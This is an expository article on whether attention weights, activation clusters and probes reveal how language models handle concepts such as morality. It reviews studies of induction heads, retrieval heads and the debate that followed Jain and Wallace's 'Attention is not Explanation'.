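# Whether attention weights and embedding clusters show how a language model reasons about a concept

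## What attention weights and activation clusters are, and what they might be evidence of

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. As it runs, it produces intermediate numbers that anyone who has the model can record. Researchers often treat two kinds of these numbers as evidence of how a model reasons about a concept such as truth, morality or belief. Attention weights are proportions, between 0 and 1, that set how much information the model copies from one word to another. Activations are vectors, or long lists of numbers, that the model produces for each word at each stage of the computation. The evidence from activations is usually a cluster, a group of vectors for related words or sentences that lie closer to one another than to other vectors.

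*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) contains a well-known example of using attention weights to explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace trained a network to score film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and it gave 0.01 to a review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". In a heatmap that shades each word by its attention weight, "waste" stands out, which suggests that the network scored the review as negative because of that word. Jain and Wallace call this conclusion tempting but argue against it by constructing quite different weights that give the same score. This interpretation predates their paper. They quote a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues for the view that "attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and they admit that one of them had himself presented attention as a source of interpretability.

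A well-known plot of activations comes from Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021). In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, they gave the language model BERT questions such as "Should I lie?" and found the line along which the resulting vectors vary most. When they placed a range of actions on that line, the things people think one should do fell towards one end and the things one should not do towards the other, with "kill people" at the extreme. They named the line BERT's "moral direction", but wrote that they did not aim to show that such models "understand" morality. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) drew a bolder conclusion from similar geometry. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, they found separate directions for five kinds of moral concern in 14 models, and took their results to show that the models are "not merely stochastic parrots mimicking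 moral language". Their case also rests on experiments that change the activations.

### From tokens to activations

Most current language models are transformers or contain large parts of one. A transformer operates on tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Its basic training task is next-token prediction, which means estimating which token is likely to follow a given stretch of text.

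A language model first looks up a vector for each token, called the token embedding. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, in which several attention heads copy information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

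The vector for one token at one layer is an activation, also called a hidden state or contextual embedding. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers each, so a 100-token text produces 1,600 activations. The token "waste" starts from the same embedding in "a waste of time" and "toxic waste", apart from any information about its position. A few layers later the two vectors differ, because attention heads have added information from the surrounding words. Elhage and colleagues think a good part of an activation may even be about other tokens.

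Researchers get a single vector for a whole sentence in different ways. Yu and colleagues take the activation of the last token. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, averages over all the tokens. Schramowski and colleagues used a version of BERT adapted to produce sentence vectors. "The model's representation of the sentence" could mean any of these vectors, and they are not the same.

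### The attention formula

Attention is older than the transformer. Quanta Magazine's *Is ‘Attention’ the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) begins its history in 2014 with Dzmitry Bahdanau, then an intern at the University of Montreal, whose task was to help get a neural network to translate English into French. Three years later Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, which dropped the word-by-word processing of earlier networks and relied on attention to relate one position to another. Their formula is

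Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V are tables with one row for each position. It is easier to follow for a single head and a single position, call it i, whose activation the head is about to update. The head multiplies activations by three matrices, fixed during training, to get three kinds of vector:

- The query, qᵢ, comes from the position that the head is updating. It determines which other positions will count as a good match.
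- A key, kⱼ, comes from each position j that the head can draw on. The better it matches the query, the more weight position j receives.
- A value, vⱼ, comes from the same position j, and is the material that the head copies from there.

The match between a query and a key is their dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The head divides this by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key. (Dot products tend to grow with the length of the vectors, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large ones would hamper training.) The softmax function then turns the scores into shares. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the attention weight on position j is

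αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √dₖ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √dₖ)

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights for one position always sum to 1. In a model that predicts the next token, a mask gives every later position a weight of zero, so a head can use only the current token and those before it. The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. Another matrix converts this sum into the vector that the head adds to the activation at position i.

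A head's query and key matrices therefore determine which positions it draws on, and its value and output matrices determine what information it moves from them. Elhage and colleagues describe these two functions as completely separable and analyse them as the query-key and output-value circuits. An attention heatmap shows the attention weights (the α's) but not the values.

A heatmap also leaves out most of the heads. The part of the original transformer that processes the input sentence has six layers of eight heads, so it produces 48 tables of weights for one sentence, and a heatmap can show only one of them or an average of several. The film-review network had only one set of weights to display, because it was a recurrent network, which passes information along the text word by word in both directions, with a single attention step just before the output. A result about that network, favourable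 or unfavourable, may not carry over to a transformer with many heads in many layers.

Some recent models have attention weights in only some of their layers. Sebastian Raschka's *hybrid attention* describes Qwen3-Next, in which three of every four layers carry information forward in a fixed-size running state and only the fourth computes softmax attention. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists several other open hybrid models, including Kimi Linear, Nemotron 3 Nano and Granite 4. The recurrent layers in these models pass information between tokens without producing softmax weights to plot.

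### Tools for comparing activations

Whether two activations count as close depends on the measure. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them, √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)². Cosine similarity compares only their directions. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). The two measures can rank pairs of vectors differently. For example, (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine of 1 and are 2 apart, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 but are only 1.41 apart. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly at right angles, so a cosine as low as 0.2 can be well above chance.

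Clustering algorithms sort vectors into groups by such a measure. The k-means method starts with k provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It returns k groups whether or not the data has any, so researchers need a way to choose k. One option is the silhouette coefficient, which compares each vector's average distance a to its own group with its average distance b to the nearest other group. It equals (b − a) / max(a, b) and approaches 1 when groups are compact and far apart. *Mapping Moral Valence of Tweets Following the Killing of George Floyd* (2021) sorted tweets into four clusters, a number chosen partly by this score and partly because the resulting clusters differed clearly in moral content. Hierarchical clustering doesn't require fixing k in advance. It starts with each vector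 in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups, which produces a tree.

Vectors with 2,048 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so most published pictures project them onto one or two dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the straight line along which the vectors spread out most, then the next at right angles to it, and so on. BERT's moral direction is one such line, and it accounted for 25.64% of the variance in the vectors that Schramowski and colleagues used to find it. t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear methods that try to keep near neighbours close together. *Morality is Non-Binary* (2024) has UMAP plots of the same moral texts from two versions of a sentence-embedding model. Virtues and vices form no distinguishable clusters in the off-the-shelf version, but they separate more clearly after training on moral labels. All projections discard some information. *Do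 Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?* (2023) reports a separation between fair and unfair judgments, but warns that simple linear projections "can be very misleading".

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the model's activations, while the model stays fixed. Most probes are linear: they compute w·h + b for an activation h and predict that the property is present if the result is above zero. If the probe does well on examples outside its training set, the property is decodable. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of six kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty, from a psychological account called Moral Foundations Theory. In OLMo-2 1B, all six probes reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, though on very small test sets. The weights w of a linear probe are a direction in activation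 space, so researchers can compare probes by cosine similarity. The six moral directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 among six non-moral directions for properties such as tense and grammaticality.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Readers tend to find a heatmap or cluster plot convincing when it matches what they would have said themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is whether people find an explanation convincing, from faithfulness, which is whether it reflects the process that produced the output. They consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here.

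Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who used it would make better decisions, since a sensible-looking heatmap would be a sign of a correct answer. But the heatmaps would contain no information about which words the model relied on. They conclude from this that neither human approval nor human performance can measure faithfulness. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation shorter than the model loses something, and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

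The "waste" reading is plausible, but anyone who knows English would pick that word out of the review without having seen the network. The moral direction has a similar appeal. Schramowski and colleagues found that positions along it correlate well with people's answers to moral questions. This is good evidence that the direction tracks something people care about, but weaker evidence about what BERT does with it.

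### Observation and intervention

Heatmaps, clusters and probes are observations, in which researchers run the model unchanged and record what happens. In an intervention, they change something inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes too. One form is ablation, which removes a component or a direction, for example by setting it to zero. Another is steering, which adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation h, giving h + αv, where α is the steering strength, not an attention weight. Yu and colleagues steered their 14 models along each of their five moral directions and measured the answers to a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and direction, the answers moved roughly in proportion to α.

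Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of evidence to explain what each kind of study can support. Their running example is refusal, when a model declines to answer a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, that association supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from the layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier part of the network might influence both the activations and the refusal. If researchers replace the activations and the refusal rate changes, they have shown that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions they tested. They have not yet found *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may fail on new kinds of prompt. The top rung concerns single cases, such as what change would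 have made the model refuse a particular prompt it complied with. An answer holds for that run and does not extend to other prompts without a further model of how the network's parts interact.

### Three claims that readings of attention and clusters run together

"The model represents morality" or "the model attends to the negative word" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

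- Presence: information about the concept is there in the model's activations.
- Use: the model's output depends on that information.
- Known steps: researchers can say how the information gets from the input to the output, and what each part of the model does to it on the way.

A successful probe or a clear cluster is the right sort of evidence that information about a concept is present in a model, given some controls. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several. Researchers can train the same probe on a network with random weights, where it often does surprisingly well. They can also retrain the probe on scrambled labels. High accuracy on these labels means that the probe is good at memorising, and reveals little about the model. It is also difficult to show that the information concerns the concept itself and not something that usually accompanies it. For example, Reblitz-Richardson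 grants that moral sentences are also emotionally charged, and that the component shared by the six moral directions might reflect emotion or evaluation in general.

None of this shows that the model uses the information. A classifier trained afterwards can pick up information that plays no part in the model's output, and Belinkov remarks that early probing work largely assumed that the model used what the classifier found. To establish use, researchers have to change the information, ideally while leaving everything else alone, and find that the output changes as one would expect from the concept. Comparing the result with the effect of an equally large change in an unrelated direction helps a good deal, since any large enough change will disturb the output.

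Showing the steps a model takes is the most demanding standard, and the clearest examples come from very small models. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with one or two layers and no feed-forward parts. From the weights of the one-layer models, they could tell that when the current token is "in", a head attends to an earlier "keep" and raises the probability of "mind". They could also predict errors. A head that promotes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because its query-key and output-value circuits cannot jointly depend on all three words. They often saw such errors. For a concept such as morality, knowing the steps would likewise mean specifying the parts, explaining what each contributes and predicting where the model will go wrong, though the account would be vastly larger for a model with dozens of layers.

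Each claim presupposes the one before it, because a model must have information to use it, and must use it before anyone can describe how. Evidence for an earlier claim does not establish a later one, and most of the trouble comes from wording that suggests it does. For example, the moral-direction plot is evidence of presence, but "how the model thinks about morality" is a claim about steps. The "waste" heatmap is harder to classify. A large part of the dispute is whether attention weights are direct evidence of use. They look like it because they are part of the model's computation, while a probe is not.

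*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes a vast literature on whether attention explains a model's output, spread across research communities that communicate too little. Defenders of attention hold that the weights do indicate what a model relies on, at least in some models and tasks; Vaswani and colleagues already hoped that attention "could yield more interpretable models". Critics reply that very different weights can produce the same output, that a heavily weighted position may contribute little, and that by the later layers a token's activation may no longer represent that token. Some researchers take clusters whose orderly geometry matches human judgments as a sign that the model has acquired the concept. Sceptics suspect that much of the order comes from the choice of texts, measure and plot, or that the information is real but the model does not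 use it. A growing number of researchers, including Joshi and colleagues, treat attention patterns and clusters as sources of hypotheses that only interventions can test. Some who run interventions doubt that these settle the matter either, because changing a model's internals can alter its behaviour without revealing how the model normally produces it.

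## The case that attention weights show what a model relies on

The case starts from the fact that, in a transformer, only attention heads can carry information from one token to another. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one. Its predictions amount to a table of which tokens tend to follow which. Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer-specific Interpretability*, call the exchange between tokens "context mixing". They treat it as the fundamental property of the architecture, and attention analysis as a "straightforward starting point" for measuring it.

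Attention weights limit which tokens can influence which positions. A head moves αᵢⱼWxⱼ from position j to position i, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, xⱼ is the activation at j, and W combines the head's value and output matrices. If αᵢⱼ is zero, the head moves nothing from j to i, regardless of xⱼ. If the weight from i to j is zero in every head of every layer, token j can affect position i only through a third position, and that route also depends on attention weights. Suppose a head in the first layer gives 0.4 to position j when updating position m, and a head in the second layer gives 0.5 to m when updating i. The two-step route from j to i then has a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Elhage and colleagues show that, with all attention weights held fixed, the output scores of a transformer without feed-forward layers are a linear function of its input tokens.

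In practice the limit is soft, because softmax never gives exactly zero weight to a position that the mask allows. A tiny weight is still good evidence that a head passes on little from a token, unless the value vector there is very large. But a large weight shows only that the head can pass on information from the token, and it takes more evidence to show what information it passed on and whether the output depended on it. The best work in defence of attention supplies some of that evidence.

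### From word alignment to grammar

Early translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector before translating it. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this vector was a bottleneck, so they let the network search the source sentence again for each word of the translation. The search weights serve as a soft alignment between the two languages, which they found to "agree well with our intuition". Translation is a favourable case for interpreting attention weights, because anyone who knows both languages can say which English word a French word corresponds to. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, though, agreement with intuition tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

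Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, replaced intuition with a score. The base version of BERT has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. They treated each head as a classifier that needs no training: given a word, its prediction is whichever other word receives the most attention. They then compared these predictions with the grammatical annotations of a collection of Wall Street Journal articles. As a baseline they used the best fixed position, for example the guess that the verb is always two words before its object. The best head for each relation had the following accuracies, in per cent:

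| Relation | Best head | Best fixed position |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun ("the cat") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and its verb | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The direct-object head is right more than twice as often as the baseline. Choosing the best of 144 heads inflates the result a little, but is unlikely to explain a gap of 47 points. The head for nouns that modify nouns is hardly better than always picking the next word, and no single head does well at grammar as a whole. Clark and colleagues also found a head that links expressions referring to the same thing, such as a name and a later description. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with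 52% for a baseline that looks for the same main word and 69% for a system of hand-written rules. When they trained a small classifier on word vectors and the attention weights of all the heads, it found the word that governs a given word 77% of the time.

These scores are strong evidence of what the heads track, but they don't show that BERT's predictions depend on those heads. Clark and colleagues did not remove the direct-object head to test whether BERT got worse at sentences with objects.

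### Induction heads

Induction heads come with that kind of evidence. Elhage and colleagues discovered them in two-layer transformers, where they complete repeated sequences: after A B … A, they raise the probability of B. Take a passage from *Harry Potter* that contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again. (For simplicity, treat each word as one token.) The mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

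1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The activation at "Dursley" now contains the information that "Mrs" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Mrs". This query matches keys that contain "Mrs" as the preceding token.
3. The key at "Dursley" is such a match, so the head gives most of its attention to that position.
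4. The head's value and output matrices copy the token found there, which raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

The rule works whatever A and B are. Induction heads don't form in ordinary one-layer models because these have no earlier head to carry out the first step. Elhage and colleagues describe induction heads as an example of how attention patterns can be both very informative and misleading. The induction head's weights often explain a prediction directly, as when the head attended to "Dursley" and predicted it again. But the previous-token head's weights seem to show only that it attends one token back, and a reader who looked at them alone would miss what they contribute to the prediction.

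Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by two properties that it must show on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The first is prefix matching, which means attending to the token that followed the current one last time. The second is copying, which means raising the probability of the attended token. Random tokens make the test hard, because ordinary knowledge of which words go together is no help. Only prefix matching is visible in a heatmap. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a formula for it. For a sequence of N = 1,000 tokens that appears twice in a row, a head's induction score is

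I = (1 / (N − 1)) Σᵢ aᵢ,ᵢ₋ₙ₊₁ (with n = N, and i running from N + 1 to 2N − 1)

where aᵢ,ⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j. This is the average weight that the head gives, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first.

Olsson and colleagues set out to show that these heads account for much of in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads appeared in the same period. The models also began to make new errors, as one would expect from a mechanism that repeats whatever came last time. For example, the first "Mrs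 Potter" became harder to predict after two occurrences of "Mrs Dursley".

Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues intervened on the architecture. They let each head mix the key at every position with the key before it:

kⱼ → σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. The change serves the same function as the previous-token head. With it, one-layer models showed the improvement in in-context learning that they had previously lacked, and deeper models showed it sooner. Finally, Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from trained models. In small models without feed-forward parts, this eliminated almost all in-context learning. They did not remove heads from their largest models, and they describe the evidence there as correlational.

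Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested larger models, including Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads. In one task the prompt contains short strings of letters. Those that repeat a pair, such as Q A Q A, have the label "Foo" and random strings have the label "Bar", and the model must label a new string. Guessing gives 50%. Crosbie and Shutova replaced the output of the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about ten heads, by its average over other texts. As a control they did the same to randomly chosen heads from the same layers. They also tried a finer intervention that left the induction heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens like the current one. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama's accuracy was as follows:

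| Task | Intact model | Random heads ablated | Induction heads ablated | Induction pattern blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (Q A Q A) | 91.3 | 85.9 | 59.7 | 65.3 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 86.5 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 74.6 | 53.0 | 56.5 |
| Word pairs by category (fruit, animal) | 99.4 | 99.3 | 96.2 | 97.3 |

The last column is the best evidence for the attention view, because blocking the pattern changes only where the heads attend. In the repetition task, the model loses 26.0 points when only the pattern is blocked, compared with 31.6 when the heads are removed. The word-pair task, which requires the heads to match similar rather than identical words, is a partial exception. The model does almost as well on it without ten of its best induction heads. Accuracy fell to 69.4% only when Crosbie and Shutova ablated 3% of all heads, while the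 random control stayed at 98.3%. Perhaps the remaining induction heads can compensate for the loss of the first ten.

Later studies also found that induction heads matter, but the size of the effect depended on the model and the measure. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little or no effect. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries information about which task the examples illustrate. In all three models tested, ablating function-vector heads lowered accuracy on tasks with a few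 examples more than ablating induction heads did. Ablating induction heads had the larger effect on how much a longer text improved prediction, which is close to what Olsson and colleagues had measured.

### Retrieval heads

A related kind of head helps models find facts in long documents. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for it with the needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question that only that sentence answers. One such sentence recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. While the model writes its answer, a head scores a hit if the token it attends to most is in the hidden sentence and is also the token that the model is writing. The head's retrieval score is

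|g ∩ k| / |k|

where k is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and g is the set of tokens for which the head scored a hit. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9.

Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, their threshold for a retrieval head, and roughly half or more scored zero. Models fine-tuned from the same base model had largely the same retrieval heads. Their head scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the base model's, compared with less than 0.1 between model families.

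A head with a high score may not do the copying, because it could attend to the right token while other parts of the model produce the answer. Wu and colleagues therefore masked the heads and repeated the test with new hidden sentences. With the top 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model's score fell below 50. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. When some retrieval heads were masked, the model's answer included the sandwich but left out Dolores Park, and when all of them were masked, it wrote a fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge.

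The weights were also informative in models that Wu and colleagues had not altered. When a model answered from the wrong part of the text, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong passage. When it made up an answer, they attended mostly to the first token, which often receives a lot of attention and is known as an attention sink. Once ablation had established what the heads do, their attention weights could reveal something about the cause of an error.

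Retrieval heads also matter outside this artificial test. On questions about recent news articles, masking them lowered the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another. Masking other heads had no significant effect. On benchmarks that include school mathematics, masking either kind of head made little difference when the model gave only an answer. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, masking retrieval heads substantially reduced its performance, and it overlooked important information in the question. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the same rule to find retrieval heads and tries to improve long-context models by optimising those heads.

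### Attention over reasoning steps

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and researchers have begun to use attention to decide which steps matter. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, do this in a system called RACE, which flags answers that are likely to be false. RACE condenses the reasoning into a few steps and averages the attention from the tokens of the answer to the tokens of each step. After normalisation, this average serves as the step's importance, wⱼ. The system then samples further chains of reasoning from the model and computes

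S = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ

where cⱼ is the average probability that another chain contradicts step j. A contradiction thus counts for more if the answer attends heavily to the step concerned.

Wang and colleagues tested the attention weights by replacing them with equal weights. On a set of questions that require several facts, this lowered the AUROC (a measure of how well the system ranks false answers above true ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) by only 0.20 to 0.55 points, from scores of about 78 to 81. Removing the whole comparison between chains lowered it by 2.0 to 3.3 points. The attention weights therefore help a little, but they come from a separate 8-billion-parameter model that processes the text after the original model has written it. At best they measure which steps are relevant to the answer, and they can't show what the original model relied on.

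Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, examined attention in the reasoning model itself, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect chain of reasoning for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. For each attention head, they averaged the weights between each pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. In some heads, this attention was concentrated on a few sentences. Bogdan and colleagues call these receiver heads and identify them by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest.

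Heads' kurtosis scores on one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their scores on the other half, so the same heads tended to stand out on different problems. The 16 strongest receiver heads mostly favoured the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, although randomly chosen heads reached 0.45. The receiver heads attended most to sentences that make a plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and little to sentences that carry out a calculation.

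To find out whether the favoured sentences matter, Bogdan and colleagues compared attention with resampling. They had the model continue 100 times from a given sentence and 100 times from the point just before it, and measured how much a different sentence at that point changed what followed. A sentence's attention from receiver heads correlated with its effect on later sentences at only 0.22 on average, though the correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 chains. They also blocked all attention to a sentence and measured the change in the model's later predictions. That change correlated with receiver-head attention at 0.19. Attention is a weak guide to a sentence's influence, but they suggest it may still be useful because it takes little computation, while resampling requires many runs.

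In another experiment, they ablated the heads themselves on 32 problems. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 27.7% when they ablated the 512 strongest receiver heads, and to 37.3% when they ablated the same number of other heads in each layer. The difference between the two conditions is statistically significant, but 512 heads are more than a quarter of the model's 1,920. With 256 heads ablated, accuracy was 48.8% without the receiver heads and 52.7% without the other heads. With 128 ablated, neither condition differed significantly from the intact model. Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but none of these results resembles the collapse that follows the loss of a few induction or retrieval heads.

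An example from Bogdan and colleagues shows why the method is still attractive. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits each to get 20. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal, which leads to 19, the correct answer. It then points out the conflict, checks its arithmetic and works out that leading zeros don't count. Receiver heads attend mostly to sentences that begin a calculation or state a key result, which divides the text into sensible stages. Resampling identifies sentence 13 as the turning point, and blocking attention reveals a link between the decision to recheck the first answer and the later discovery of the conflict. The researchers acknowledge that a sentence's position also affects how much attention it can receive, but their exploratory checks gave no sign that this invalidates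 the results.

In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) diagnosed reasoning errors by multiplying each attention weight by a gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would alter the prediction error, and averaging the results by reasoning step. They cited Jain and Wallace as a reason not to use raw weights. In chains that ended in a wrong answer, the early layers depended mostly on the current step, and the later layers lost their connection to earlier steps sooner. Xu and colleagues then raised the share of attention going to the question and earlier steps whenever it fell below a set floor. Together with a second change, which adds a summary of the previous step to the activation at the start of the next, this improved accuracy in all five models they tested. The result supports the idea that a model's reasoning depends on where it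 attends, although the overall gain does not show how much of the improvement came from the attention change and how much from the added summary.

### A named head, a stated rule and a test beyond the heatmap

The evidence for induction and retrieval heads is much better than for most heatmaps because researchers identified particular heads instead of averaging over many, stated a rule for where those heads attend and what they copy, and tested it by changing the heads and measuring the model's output, with other heads as a control. The rule was precise enough to predict errors such as the one on "Mrs Potter". For the grammatical heads in BERT, researchers stated a rule but didn't ablate the heads. They did ablate receiver heads, but the description "concentrates on a few sentences" gives little information about what the heads do with those sentences. RACE uses average weights and doesn't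 explain what any particular head does.

The last of these requirements matters because a head's attention weights can stay the same when its contribution is removed. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) tests heads that look like induction heads by setting their output to zero after they compute their attention weights. This leaves the calculation of the weights unchanged, so a heatmap of one of these heads would not by itself show that its output had been removed.

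The rules established so far mostly concern finding a particular token and copying it. A comparable rule for a concept such as honesty would have to specify which tokens a head attends to when honesty is at issue and what information it takes from them, but none of these studies provides one.

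## The dispute over whether attention explains predictions

The evidence for induction heads came from experiments on particular heads, but most people who use attention as an explanation simply look at a heatmap and take the most heavily weighted words as the reason for the output. A dispute about this practice began in 2019. The early experiments mostly used text classifiers like the film-review network, which are tiny compared with today's language models and have only one or two attention steps.

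In such a network, an encoder produces a hidden state hₜ for each word. The encoder is usually an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, so one word's hidden state can contain information about any other word. The attention step computes the weighted sum Σₜ αₜhₜ, and an output layer converts it into a prediction.

### Jain and Wallace's two tests

Jain and Wallace expected attention weights that faithfully explain a prediction to agree with other measures of each word's importance. They also expected different weights to lead to a different prediction, since otherwise a heatmap of those other weights would be an equally good explanation. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

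For the first test they used two other measures of importance. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in a word's input, while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and records how far the prediction moves. To compare two rankings of the words they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. These are some of the average correlations with attention (where there are two figures, they are for the two classes):

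| Task | Gradient, LSTM encoder | Leave-one-out, LSTM encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Diabetes, from hospital notes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

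A correlation of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient rank about 68% of word pairs in the same order. Agreement is much higher with the averaging encoder, which computes each hidden state from one word alone. Jain and Wallace therefore suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the low agreement. It mixes information from many words into each hidden state, but the heatmap shows the weight on that state as if it belonged to a single word.

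"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledges that τ may understate how well attention agrees with the gradient and leave-one-out measures, because a long text contains many unimportant words whose order is mostly noise. But this noise should also lower the correlation between the gradient and leave-one-out, and those two generally agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either.

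For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states the same and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. This change was often small, even when one word originally had most of the weight. For the review containing "what a waste of time", it was 0.006.

They then searched for weights α̃ that differ as much as possible from the network's own weights α but give nearly the same prediction:

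maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to |ŷ(α̃) − ŷ(α)| ≤ 0.01

Here ŷ is the prediction, and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, for sets that don't overlap. For many texts, the search came close to that maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the score stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either is misleading.

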